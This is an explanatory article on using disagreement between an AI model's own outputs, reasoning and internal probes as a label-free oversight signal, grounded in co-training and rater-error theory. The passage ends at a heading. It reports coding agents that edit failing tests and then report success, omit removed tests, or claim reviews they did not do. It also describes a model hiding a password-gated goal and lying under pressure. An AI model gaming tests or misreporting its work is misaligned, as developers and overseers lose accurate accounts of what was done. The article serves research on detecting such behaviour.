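# Cross-view disagreement inside a model as a signal for oversight

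## What does it mean for a model to disagree with itself?

Checking for cross-view disagreement means comparing an AI model's output with other evidence from the same model. A language model, a neural network that produces text, can answer a question, answer a reworded version of it, and write out reasoning before it answers. Each time, it also computes many internal numbers, which researchers can record. These sources of evidence usually support the same answer. When they conflict, an overseer has a reason to look closer, and can notice the conflict without knowing the right answer.

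People often have to oversee AI without knowing the right answer. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, and *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of it. Amodei and colleagues (2016) defined it as the problem of making limited human oversight suffice for training. Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. In the more abstract terms of *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), people want a model to compute a function they cannot compute themselves, so it is unclear how they could train a model to do it or check afterwards that it does.

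The known correct answer for an item is its *label*. Researchers have labels when they build a test set because they pick questions with settled answers, but a developer who asks an AI to repair a program usually has none. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) that labels are missing where oversight matters most. But a contradiction can be detected without labels. In their example, one sentence says that 61 is smaller than 72 and another says that it is larger. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, and we can tell this without knowing which sentence is true. This kind of test is a *consistency check*. A model that accepts only the false sentence is just as wrong but passes the check.

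Gorbett and colleagues compared two different models, as did *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026), in which a second model scores the output of the first. Views inside a single model come from the same weights and training, so there is more reason to worry that they will fail together.

### Views and their grounding

A *view* is one way of getting a verdict on a question from a model. Its *grounding* is the information and computation that the verdict depends on. *Disagreement* means two views give different verdicts on the same question. The question has to be the same in meaning, and the wording of the answers can mislead. For example, a model that answers "yes" to both "Is this code correct?" and "Does this code contain a bug?" has contradicted itself, even though it used the same word each time.

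How useful a second view is depends on what it is based on. If someone asks a model the same question twice, both answers draw on the same prompt and weights, so whatever misled the model the first time will probably mislead it again. Ideally, the two views would be conditionally independent, meaning that once the true answer is known, one view's verdict provides no further information about the other's. This ideal is familiar from co-training, a 1998 learning method.

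The easiest way to get a second view is to sample another answer. A language model normally draws each next word at random from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield different answers, and comparing them shows how widely the distribution spreads. Rephrasing the question exposes answers that depend on wording. Negating it reverses the expected answer, which helps detect a model that tends to say "yes". Gorbett and colleagues cite earlier work that found language models often answer inconsistently when questions are rephrased or negated.

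An overseer can also compare generation with verification by having the model produce an answer, then asking it in a separate prompt whether that answer is right. This only helps if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave a small model 1,200 logical conclusions to verify, half of them valid and half made invalid by a single edit. The model answered "yes" every time, and a verifier that does this will agree with anything a generator produces.

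Another comparison keeps the question the same and changes the situation around it. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) compares a model's answers when asked about a proposition three times without pressure, which are used to establish what it believes, with its statement under a prompt that gives it an incentive to lie. This separates honesty from accuracy, since a model can honestly state a false belief. In an example from *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a model was asked which method cracks passwords quickly. It chose rainbow tables in a neutral setting, but brute force after the user wrote that they needed to get into their boss's email without permission.

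Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning can contradict the answer. *AI Deception* (2025) describes reasoning that concludes in favour of option A before the model selects option B. An overseer who reads the reasoning is still reading the model's output, which may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

*Activations* come closer to that computation. They are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes an input. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as truth, from activations. The simplest kind is the linear probe, which Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, describe as a logistic regression on the activations at one layer of the network and one token (a word or a piece of a word). If $h$ is the list of activations, the probe computes

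$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. That training usually takes labelled examples. A probe needs no labels at the moment of use, but somebody needed them earlier.

A probe can detect information that never appears in a model's output. FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit, built a model that inserts the word "incidentally" into its answers to physics questions and, when questioned, denies having any hidden goal unless the questioner gives a password. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2025) argues that the model's internals may contain evidence of the goal even if its denials contain none. The article also acknowledges that a linear probe can extract only what the network represents linearly, and that researchers can identify the wrong representation.

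For a model that accepts images and text, each kind of input can provide a different view of the same question. An overseer might show the model a chart as an image, then give it the same figures as a text table. *Multimodal View Training* (2026) notes that a model can predict different probabilities for the answer depending on which version it is given.

Probes and many other detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold for flagging a case. AUROC measures performance without a chosen threshold. It is the chance that a detector scores a random bad case above a random good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC can differ sharply from accuracy. The model that answered "yes" 1,200 times was right exactly half the time, yet a probe on its activations separated valid from broken conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

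*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) scores several views of one model, Qwen3.6-27B, on this scale. Its test cases include flattering agreement with the user, lying under pressure and cheating on coding tasks. Asking the model itself a follow-up question gave a mean AUROC of 0.776. A decoder that translates activations into words reached 0.796, and a separate, more capable model that read the transcript reached 0.828. An extra "observer" role, which the researchers trained inside the model to describe its behaviour accurately, reached 0.907. All four methods did much better than guessing, but none is accurate enough to use without supervision.

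### A coding agent that edits a test

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to fix a bug in a program with automated tests. The agent changes the code, but one test still fails. It then edits that test to expect whatever the code now produces, reruns the tests, and reports that they all pass.

Similar cases occur in ordinary use. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) describes an agent that had to update some integration tests and removed one that was failing. The agent mentioned the removal in its reasoning, but in its summary for the user it wrote "Integration Tests Converted", with a tick. Zhang found severe cases of overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions with coding agents. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*,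 Yang, He and colleagues (2026) drew on the same collection and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 work reports. The figures differ mostly because Zhang counts only flagrant or consequential cases, while Yang and colleagues count any claim that goes beyond what the agent's records establish, even one that might turn out to be true. The higher figure matters because developers rarely follow each step, and the report is often their main account of what happened.

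Anyone comparing views here first needs to state the question carefully. "All tests pass" is literally true once the agent has edited the test, but the developer wants to know whether the code passes the tests as the developer wrote them.

| View | How an overseer gets it | What its verdict depends on | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report | Reads the agent's closing message | What the agent chose to write for the developer | Yes |
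| Neutral question | Asks the same model in a fresh context | The material the overseer supplies | No, if that material shows the edit |
| Written reasoning | Reads the text before the report | What the model wrote down while working | No, if the text mentions the edit |
| Probe | Runs a classifier on the activations behind the report | The property the probe learned to read | Unclear |
| Test log | Reads the output of the last test run | The test files as they stood at that run | Yes |

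The report and the log agree, and both are misleading. The log counts as a view because an overseer can get a verdict from it, even though it isn't the model's opinion. But the log is partly grounded in the agent's edit, so it can't serve as an outside check on that edit. The fresh context has a similar weakness. The model may pick out the altered test if it is given the history of changes, but if it is given only the finished files, it has a passing suite to go on.

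The probe's entry is "unclear" because Hollinsworth and colleagues built their probe to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and deliberately excluded statements that are true but misleading. A probe of that kind could fail to flag "all tests pass" and still be working as designed.

The evidence is mixed on whether simply asking an agent produces a different verdict from its report. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave three Claude models programming tasks whose tests no correct solution could pass, so every pass was a cheat. The models cheated 55 times, always by writing code to suit the faulty test. At the end of each conversation, Ghosh asked for a final report on what the model had changed and why, and all 55 reports disclosed the cheating. Before that request, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 had mentioned it in none of their 52 cases. In contrast, the UK's AI Security Institute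 found that models did not reliably report their cheating when asked, according to results that CyberScoop covered in July 2026. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* also describes a model that falsely claims to have run some code and maintains the claim when asked a follow-up question. Ghosh's request invited disclosure, including of "anything they should know", which may explain part of the difference.

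### What a flag may mean

If the agent's reasoning mentions the edited test but its report does not, the overseer has a sign of a possible problem but still has to work out what caused the mismatch.

A model's false statement may simply be a mistake. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that added code to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent's routine was discarding every database command because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent discovered this only after the user objected, and nothing in the episode suggests it knew the report was false when it wrote it.

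Disagreement within a model may reflect uncertainty, in which case neither view deserves much trust. *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) applies this idea to several descriptions of one image. The further the descriptions scatter around their average, the less the text is taken to determine the image, and the lower the confidence should be. Answers can also vary by chance. Hopkins and colleagues found that a hint about the user's opinion sometimes changed a model's answer at random, in either direction, so counting only the changes towards the user's opinion would misclassify some of that noise as flattery. When they had a second model review their candidate lies, about a quarter of the labels changed.

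A model may also disagree with itself because it is deceiving someone, which means stating something it represents as false so that they believe it. This definition attributes a belief and a purpose to the model, and how far language models have either is disputed. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) distinguishes strategic deception from error and from trained reflex. In its example of a reflex, researchers trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user is named Alice; the model probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything. The paper adds that a model given a role-play prompt may only be playing a part, and that a prompt can change what a model believes, so that it contradicts itself even though it answers honestly both times.

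Hollinsworth and colleagues still require belief but no longer require purpose. They accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something: clear evidence in its context, the answer it gives once the pressure is removed, or training it could not have done well on without learning the fact. The coding agent meets the first, since its context contains the record of its own edit.

An overseer can also act on a mismatch between what a model says and what it did, without deciding what the model believes or whether it lied. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) checks an agent's final response against the transcript of its actions, for instance to see whether it opened a file that it claims to have read. Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final response either claimed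 a complete review or did not mention the omission.

### False alarms and silence

Disagreement fails as a signal when it appears but nothing is wrong. In a pilot with a small model, Ghosh tried a rule that looked only at the agent's actions. It marked nine runs as false claims of completion because the agent had edited a contradictory test and declared the task done. All nine reports disclosed the edit, though some said the agent had "fixed a typo in the regression test", which is arguably inaccurate. Some edits to tests are also correct, because tests need to change when a developer changes what the program should do.

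The opposite failure is *false agreement*, in which two views support the same false claim, so nothing is flagged. In the coding example, this happens if the reasoning doesn't mention the edit, the fresh context contains only the finished files, and the log covers only the last run. All three views then support the report, and adding more views based on the same evidence would only make the wrong verdict look better supported. How often false agreement happens depends on *error correlation*, the degree to which two views tend to be wrong on the same items. An overseer can correct a false alarm by investigating it, which takes some time. False agreement prompts no investigation, so an overseer who looks only at flagged cases never finds out how many errors were missed.

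## When does agreement between two views show that they are right?

In the late 1990s, machine-learning researchers began to work out when an observer without labels can rule out false agreement. They wanted to train classifiers on unlabelled examples, not to study oversight, and they used agreement between two classifiers in place of the missing labels.

### Co-training on web pages

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) wanted a program to identify the home pages of university courses. Labelling pages by hand took a lot of work, but unlabelled pages were easy to collect. Each page came with two descriptions, the words on the page itself and the words in the links on other pages that pointed to it.

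Their method, *co-training*, starts with a small labelled set and trains one classifier on each description. Each classifier then labels the unlabelled pages it is most confident about and adds them to the shared training set. Both retrain, and the cycle repeats. For example, a link that reads "my advisor" probably points to a faculty member's page. The link classifier can label that page, which gives the page classifier an example of the words faculty pages contain.

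Blum and Mitchell tested this on pages from four computer science departments. Co-training halved the error of the page classifier and of a classifier that combined both descriptions, compared with training on the labelled pages alone. The link classifier improved less, possibly because links contain few words.

Their theory rests on two assumptions. The first is that each view suffices alone: some function of the page's words gives the right label for every page, and so does some function of the link's words. The second is conditional independence. If $x_1$ is the page's words, $x_2$ the link's words and $y$ the true label, then

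$$P(x_1 \mid x_2, y) = P(x_1 \mid y).$$

Once we know that a page is a course page, the words in its links tell us nothing more about the words on it.

Independence matters because the link classifier makes mistakes, and the page classifier trains on them. If the views are conditionally independent, those mistakes fall at random among pages of the same class. The page classifier then has no pattern of mistakes to learn, and with enough examples the noise averages out. Blum and Mitchell proved that unlabelled data can then turn a predictor slightly better than chance into one as accurate as desired, as long as the classifier can learn from randomly mislabelled examples. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always identical, however, the second view may add nothing.

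Blum and Mitchell's extended proof allows considerable violations of the first assumption if the second holds. Suppose the best page classifier and the best link classifier both give "yes" on 40% of pages, both give "no" on 40%, and contradict each other on the remaining 20%, half in each direction. The proof still covers this case because it requires only that the product of the two agreeing shares exceed the product of the two disagreeing shares by some margin.

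Independence is harder to defend. Blum and Mitchell call it somewhat plausible, since different people usually write the page and the link, but they also point out that if it held, only four pairs of classifiers could agree on every page: the correct pair, the pair with both answers reversed, a pair that always gives "yes" and a pair that always gives "no". But pages and links have more in common than the label. If Spanish pages mostly attract Spanish links, a pair of classifiers that detects Spanish will agree almost perfectly, even though neither classifier can identify course pages.

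### What agreement carries information about

Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester (2001), in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, turned agreement into a bound on error. They started from mutual information, written $I(A;B)$, which measures how much knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. Let $h_1$ and $h_2$ be the verdicts of the two views and $Y$ the true label. If the views are linked only through $Y$, then anything $h_1$ reveals about $h_2$ must pass through $Y$, so

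$$I(h_1;h_2) \le I(h_1;Y).$$

This is the data-processing inequality. An observer can estimate the left side without labels, and it sets a minimum for the right side, which the observer wants to know. Agreement alone isn't enough, since two views that always answer "yes" agree every time, but their mutual information is zero because their answers don't vary.

Without conditional independence, a second term appears:

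$$I(h_1;h_2) \le I(h_1;Y) + I(h_1;h_2 \mid Y).$$

Agreement between two views can come both from the truth and from anything else they share, such as the language of the page. We cannot tell from agreement alone how much comes from each.

The full theorem also covers *partial rules*, which may abstain. A partial rule returns one of $k$ labels, or the symbol $\bot$ for no verdict. Write $\hat P$ for a frequency in the unlabelled sample. For each label $i$, Dasgupta and colleagues compute

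$$\gamma_i = \hat P(h_1=i \mid h_2=i,\, h_1\neq\bot) - \hat P(h_1\neq i \mid h_2=i,\, h_1\neq\bot) - 2\varepsilon_i.$$

The first term is how often $h_1$ agrees when $h_2$ gives label $i$, and the second is how often $h_1$ gives some other label. The last is an allowance for sampling error, which shrinks with more unlabelled data and grows with the complexity of the rules. If $\gamma_i$ is above zero for every label, then with high probability

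$$P(h_1\neq i \mid f(Y)=i,\, h_1\neq\bot) \le \frac{\hat P(h_1\neq i \mid h_2=i,\, h_1\neq\bot)+\varepsilon_i}{\gamma_i},$$

where $f$ matches each true label to the verdict that $h_1$ gives most often for it. In words, if the two rules agree clearly more than half the time on every label, their rate of disagreement, somewhat inflated, is a ceiling on the error rate. Suppose that $h_1$ agrees with 90% of the "yes" verdicts from $h_2$, and that the sample is large enough to ignore $\varepsilon_i$. Then $\gamma_i$ is 0.8, and $h_1$ misses at most 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%, of the true "yes" items on which it gives a verdict.

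The bound is more useful when a rule is allowed to abstain. Suppose a rule answers one item in a hundred and is always right when it does. If it had to guess on the rest, its overall accuracy would be little better than chance. The theorem covers only the items the rule answers, so it can still show that the rule is reliable on those items.

The theorem guarantees that $f$ pairs the true labels with the verdicts one to one, but no amount of unlabelled data can show which label goes with which verdict. With two labels, the views agree equally well whether they have "true" and "false" the right way round or swapped. Dasgupta and colleagues suggest using a small number of labelled examples to determine the pairing.

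### Two error rates, one rate of disagreement

The simplest case shows why disagreement bounds error. Take a question with two possible answers and two views that never abstain. The first is wrong with probability $e_1$, the second with probability $e_2$, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, so the rate of disagreement is

$$d = e_1(1-e_2) + e_2(1-e_1).$$

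Subtracting $e_1$ from the disagreement rate $d$ gives $d - e_1 = e_2(1-2e_1)$, which cannot be negative if $e_1$ is below one half. The same argument works for $e_2$ if it is also below one half. So the views disagree at least as often as each one errs.

If the first view is wrong 10% of the time and the second 5%, then $d = 0.095 + 0.045 = 0.14$. Out of 1,000 items, we would expect:

| | Second view right | Second view wrong |
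|---|---|---|
| **First view right** | 855 | 45 |
| **First view wrong** | 95 | 5 |

The views agree on 860 items and are wrong on 5 of those, or about 0.6%. The better view alone is wrong 5% of the time, so under these conditions agreement is strong evidence that the views are right.

The 140 disagreements are harder to use. The first view is wrong in 95 of them and the second in 45, but an overseer without labels sees only the total. The disagreement rate would also be 14% if one view were perfect and the other erred 14% of the time, or if each erred about 7.6% of the time. A third independent view can help separate the two error rates, but these are averages over many items, and the theorem doesn't identify which view is wrong on any particular item.

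The requirement that each view be right more than half the time also matters, because a low disagreement rate doesn't rule out the swapped-label problem. Two independent views that are each wrong 90% of the time disagree on 18% of items, the same as two that are each wrong 10% of the time.

Agreement can also mislead when one class is rare, and this problem is easier to miss. Suppose 2% of an agent's reports are dishonest, and two views pass every report as honest. Each view has an error rate of only 2% and they never disagree, yet both are wrong on every dishonest report. They even satisfy conditional independence, since a verdict that never changes can't depend on anything. The inequality holds only if each view does better than chance on the honest reports and on the dishonest ones separately. A low overall error rate doesn't establish that when dishonest reports are rare.

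### Weaker assumptions

Even where both views do better than chance on every class, a yes-or-no label is usually too coarse to make them independent. Dasgupta and colleagues motivate the independence assumption with an example from grammar, where a phrase and the sentence around it may be nearly independent once we know that the phrase names a person. "This program is wrong" is a less detailed description because it covers both subtle and obvious bugs, and a subtle bug is likely to escape both views.

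Abney (2002), in *Bootstrapping*, argued that real data typically violate conditional independence and proposed *weak dependence* in its place. In the form that Balcan, Blum and Yang (2004), in *Co-Training and Expansion*, give it, we look only at items with the same true label. Take any group $S_1$ of inputs in the first view and any group $S_2$ in the second. Weak dependence requires

$$P(S_2 \mid S_1) \ge \alpha\, P(S_2)$$

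for some fixed $\alpha$ above zero. The views may influence each other, but nothing in one view can make an otherwise possible input in the other view impossible. Abney showed that agreement on unlabelled data still limits error under dependence of a restricted kind. The guarantee gets weaker as $\alpha$ falls, however. Suppose a classifier on the second view captures 99% of the positive items that the first view picked out. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, it is certain to capture only 90% of all positive items. Checking $\alpha$ directly also takes labels, because the condition applies within each true class.

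Balcan, Blum and Yang went further and asked only that correct labels be able to spread. In their setting, a classifier is either confident that an item is positive or has no verdict. Among the true positives, they compare the share on which exactly one view is confident with the shares on which both are or neither is. The data are *expanding* if, for some $c$ above zero and any two sets of confident items,

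$$P(\text{exactly one}) \ge c \cdot \min\big[P(\text{both}),\, P(\text{neither})\big].$$

As long as one view is confident about some items that the other is not, it can supply labels the other lacks, and the confident sets grow with each round of training. If both views were confident about exactly the same items, co-training would stall.

Expansion permits very strong dependence between the views. In one of Balcan and colleagues' examples, the second view is a copy of the first except for one randomly chosen coordinate, which is redrawn. This example violates weak dependence but still satisfies expansion. To allow this much dependence, the main proof requires classifiers that are never wrong when they are confident. When Balcan and colleagues relaxed this requirement in a rough analysis, wrong labels spread along with right ones, and accuracy could fall quickly once the confident sets had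 covered most of the positives. Expansion is also a condition for successful training, and it doesn't let us bound the error of two finished verdicts by their disagreement.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, extended the idea to a strong student model that learns from a weaker teacher model's labels. They assume that items with wrong labels have many neighbours, such as paraphrases, with right ones. A student that treats most neighbours alike can't copy the wrong labels without getting the neighbours wrong too, so it has a reason to depart from its teacher. To show the danger of agreement, they use a teacher that judges reviews by two words, "incredible" and "horrible". A student that only weighs individual words can match every label by learning the same two words, and it then repeats all the teacher's mistakes. A linear probe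 on a pretrained language model's representation of the text did better than the teacher. Lang and colleagues also proved that researchers can in principle check the neighbour assumption, their version of expansion, on a finite sample instead of taking it on trust.

Sridharan and Kakade (2008), in *An Information Theoretic Framework for Multi-view Learning*, dropped any limit on dependence between the views. They assume only that each view is approximately redundant once the other is known:

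$$I(Y;X_2 \mid X_1) \le \varepsilon \quad\text{and}\quad I(Y;X_1 \mid X_2) \le \varepsilon.$$

Someone who has seen either view learns almost nothing more about the label from the other. Neither view has to be accurate. Under some further conditions on how errors are measured, Sridharan and Kakade proved that a learner who keeps only predictors that tend to agree loses little by discarding the rest. The extra average loss is at most $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, plus a term for how well the available predictors can do. The square root loosens the bound, so an $\varepsilon$ of 0.01 allows an extra loss of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

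That result justifies looking for good predictors among those that agree, but predictors can agree without being good. For example, two identical copies of a useless view satisfy the assumption with $\varepsilon = 0$ and never disagree.

Researchers also differ on whether disagreement helps or harms co-training, but their results are compatible. *Efficient Generalization via Multimodal Co-Training under Data Scarcity and Distribution Shift* (2025) derives a bound in which the benefit grows with the views' conditional independence and shrinks as they disagree more about labels. Wang and Zhou (2017), in *Theoretical Foundation of Co-Training and Disagreement-Based Algorithms*, proved that two classifiers can improve each other if they disagree a lot at the start. In the first round, their bound on a classifier's error improves only if, after retraining, the classifier's rate of disagreement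 with the other one exceeds the other's error rate plus half its own starting error rate. If both start with 20% error, they have to disagree on more than 30% of examples. Classifiers that always agree can't improve each other, but a label that the views dispute is also more likely to be wrong. Disagreement helps when it arises because one view contains information that the other lacks.

### When one view shows something else

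All of this assumes that both views describe the same thing. This can fail when a camera is blocked or a link leads to an irrelevant page. *Multi-View Learning in the Presence of View Disagreement* (Christoudias, Urtasun and Darrell, 2008) studied people who answered yes-or-no questions by speaking and by moving their heads. Someone may say "yes" without nodding. The video then shows no answer, and a method that pushes the two views to agree will learn that a still head means "yes".

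Christoudias and colleagues treat such footage as a "background" class and detect it from the company it keeps. They assume that a real nod occurs only with a spoken "yes" or with background noise, whereas a still head can occur with any answer. So a still head leaves more uncertainty about the speech than a nod does. Their filter measures this uncertainty as conditional entropy, which is high when many values of one view remain likely after we have seen the other. The filter works in three steps:

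1. For each item, compute the entropy of the speech given the video, and of the video given the speech.
2. Compare each figure with its average over the unlabelled data. A figure below the average suggests that the view we started from shows a real answer, and a figure above it suggests background.
3. If one view appears to show a real answer and the other background, mark the item as a view disagreement and don't let either view label the other.

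Christoudias and colleagues tested the filter on recordings of 15 people, replacing some of the video or audio with background. They then used speech labels to train a head-gesture classifier. The standard method and the filtered one both worked well when less than 20% of items were corrupted. With up to 50% corrupted, the standard method failed, but the filtered one still learned an accurate classifier. Beyond 50%, the filtered method also became unreliable.

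The filter works only if background appears alongside many different answers. If a fault always paired a still head with the same spoken word, that pairing would be as predictable as a real nod with a real "yes", and the filter would not remove it.

### The coding agent's report and test log

When an agent edits a failing test to make it pass and then reports success, its report and the test log agree, but both are wrong. Suppose an agent attempts 200 repairs, and the code would pass the developer's original tests in 100 of them. In 30 of the other 100, the agent edits the test and reports success. In the remaining 70, it leaves the tests alone and reports that they fail. The report and the test log agree in all 200 cases, and both are wrong in 30.

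Neither view is sufficient alone, because neither separates the 30 edited cases from real successes. The two views are also not conditionally independent. The log shows a pass in 30% of the 100 failures, but in all of the failures reported as successes. Two independent views with these error rates would disagree on 42 of the 100 failures, whereas the report and the log disagree on none because the edit determines both.

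Weak dependence fails too. The report shows a failure in 70% of the failing cases but in none of those where the log shows a pass, and no $\alpha$ above zero allows that. Expansion also fails when "the code fails" is the positive class. Both views show 70 of the failures, neither shows the other 30, and no case shows up as a failure in only one view. Co-training on these two views would therefore never reach the cases with edited tests. The entropy filter finds nothing either, because each view predicts the other perfectly.

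Approximate redundancy is the only assumption that holds, with $\varepsilon = 0$. It holds because the log adds no information to the report, and for the same reason, their agreement is no reassurance that they are right.

A better second view would depend on something the edit doesn't control. Suppose the overseer gives the same model the full history of changes in a fresh context, and it detects 27 of the 30 edits and makes no mistakes on the other 170 cases. It then disagrees with the report in 13.5% of the 200 cases, still slightly below the report's 15% error rate. Both views wrongly pass the code in three cases, whereas we would expect about one if their errors were independent. The agent's written reasoning and a probe on its activations probably overlap with the report even more, since they come from the same run that produced it.

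When the report and the fresh context disagree about a single repair, the agent may have hidden a failure, or the fresh context may have misread a legitimate change to the test. To find out which, the developer can restore the original test, run it, and check whether it still describes what the program should do.

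## Can error rates be estimated from agreement alone?

In the coding example, we know the fresh context caught 27 of the 30 edited tests only because the example came with the right answers. Without those answers, an overseer would have to work out the error rates from how often each pair of views agrees. Medicine has the same problem when several doctors assess a patient whose true condition nobody can establish. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) showed how to estimate each doctor's error rates from the verdicts alone.

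Walter and Irwig (1988), in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk*, describe one of their data sets. Five anaesthetists rated patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of the five rated every patient three times. The model gives each patient one true category and each rater a table of error rates, which holds the chance of every rating for every true category. It also assumes that the ratings are conditionally independent. Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, write the probability of one patient's ratings $y_1,\ldots,y_J$ as

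$$P(y_1,\ldots,y_J)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\pi_k\prod_{j=1}^{J}\theta_{j,k,y_j}.$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of patients in category $k$, and $\theta_{j,k,y}$ is the chance that rater $j$ gives rating $y$ to a patient in category $k$. Nobody observes $k$, so the formula sums over all the categories.

Dawid and Skene look for the shares and error rates that make the observed ratings most probable. Their tool is the EM algorithm, which works in rounds:

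1. Guess each patient's true category, for example from the majority of the ratings.
2. Treat the guesses as labels and calculate every rater's error rates.
3. Use those error rates to work out how probable each category is for each patient, giving more weight to the more reliable raters.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The method can settle on a poor answer if the first guesses are bad. Pullin and colleagues add that it often returns error rates of exactly 0 or 1, which are rarely plausible.

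### Why two views are too few

For yes-or-no questions, Walter and Irwig compare the number of unknowns with the number of independent quantities in the data. Each of the $R$ observers has two unknown error rates, one for missed cases and one for false alarms, and the share of true cases is also unknown, which makes $2R+1$ unknowns. The observers' verdicts on an item can combine in $2^R$ ways. The shares of items with each combination must add up to one, so only $2^R-1$ of them are independent.

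| Observers | Unknowns | Independent numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |

With two observers, many different sets of error rates fit the data equally well. Three observers supply just enough numbers to estimate the error rates, and four supply six more than needed, which a statistician can use to test whether the model fits.

Two observers can be enough if they examine two groups in which the condition is more common in one than in the other. If each observer's error rates are the same in both groups, the results provide six independent numbers for estimating six unknowns. Walter and Irwig give the example of two tuberculosis tests that doctors used in two populations. An overseer could try this on a batch of easy tasks and a batch of hard ones, but the views' error rates would probably differ between the batches, as well as the share of failures.

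### The formula for three views

A simpler version of the problem has a solution short enough to derive here. Write "yes" as $+1$ and "no" as $-1$, let $y$ be the true answer, and let $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ be the three verdicts. Assume that the views err independently and that each is as likely to err on a true "yes" as on a true "no". For each view, define

$$a = 2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1,$$

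so that a guesser has $a=0$ and a perfect view has $a=1$.

The product $v_1y$ is $+1$ when the first view is right and $-1$ when it is wrong, so its average is $a_1$. Since $y^2=1$, we can write $v_1v_2$ as $(v_1y)(v_2y)$. The errors are independent, so the average of this product is the product of the averages. If $c_{12}$ is the average of $v_1v_2$, then

$$c_{12}=a_1a_2,\qquad c_{13}=a_1a_3,\qquad c_{23}=a_2a_3.$$

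An overseer can measure $c_{12}$ without labels, because it is the share of items on which the two views agree minus the share on which they disagree. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third removes $a_2$ and $a_3$:

$$a_1^2=\frac{c_{12}\,c_{13}}{c_{23}}.$$

Suppose the views are 90%, 80% and 70% accurate. Their $a$ values are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, which gives $c_{12}=0.48$, $c_{13}=0.32$ and $c_{23}=0.24$. An overseer who knows only these three averages gets $a_1^2=0.48\times0.32/0.24=0.64$, so $a_1=0.8$ and the first view is 90% accurate. With the first two views alone, the overseer would know only that $a_1a_2=0.48$, and many pairs of accuracies satisfy that equation.

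*A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing* (Bonald and Combes, 2016) uses this formula to rate people who label data for small payments. Because of the swapped-label problem, Bonald and Combes also have to assume that the views are right more often than wrong overall. The formula fails if one of the three views is only guessing, and it needs a lot of data if the views are weak. In their guarantee, the number of items needed grows with $1/a^4$, where $a$ reflects how reliable the best available views are. Halving $a$ from 0.8 to 0.4 multiplies that number by 16, and they proved that no method can do much better. *Fast and Three-rious* (2020) applies the formula to automatic labelling rules and calls it the "triplet method". Its error bound also grows steeply as accuracy approaches chance.

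### When two of the three share errors

Now keep the same accuracies but let the first two views make some of the same mistakes. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 2% of items. Suppose that both are wrong on 5%. They then agree more often, and $c_{12}$ rises from 0.48 to 0.60. The third view still errs independently, so the other two averages don't change. The formula now gives:

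| View | True accuracy | Estimate with independent errors | Estimate with shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 95% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 84% |
| 3 | 70% | 70% | 68% |

When two of the three views share errors, they agree more often than they would if their errors were independent. The formula attributes this extra agreement to accuracy, so it overestimates the accuracy of those two views and underestimates that of the third, which appears to disagree with two better ones.

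The effect on individual verdicts is larger. When the first two views agree and the third dissents, the estimates imply that the pair is right about 98% of the time, but it is actually right 87% of the time, so the risk of error is about six times what the overseer believes. The overseer can't detect this from the three averages. The formula would produce an impossible accuracy, above 100%, only if the first two views were both wrong on more than 8.75% of items.

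The coding agent's report and test log are an extreme case. They agree on all 200 repairs, and the fresh context disagrees with them on 27, so $c_{12}=1$ and the other two averages are both 0.73. The formula estimates that the report and the log are 100% accurate and the fresh context is 86.5% accurate. Their true accuracies are 85%, 85% and 98.5%. An overseer who trusted these estimates would discard the only view that detected the edited tests.

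The same doubt can arise with real data. Walter and Irwig describe three readers who checked the chest X-rays of 1,692 workers from asbestos mines and mills for thickening of the lining around the lungs. Under the model, readers 1 and 3 missed an estimated 24% and 25% of true cases, and reader 2 missed an estimated 36%. Reader 2 may have been less accurate or used different criteria, but Walter and Irwig note that the results would also fit if readers 1 and 3 shared errors. The estimates were also imprecise. Only about 5% of the workers seemed to have the condition, and the standard error on reader 2's figure was 17 percentage points.

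### From verdicts to scores

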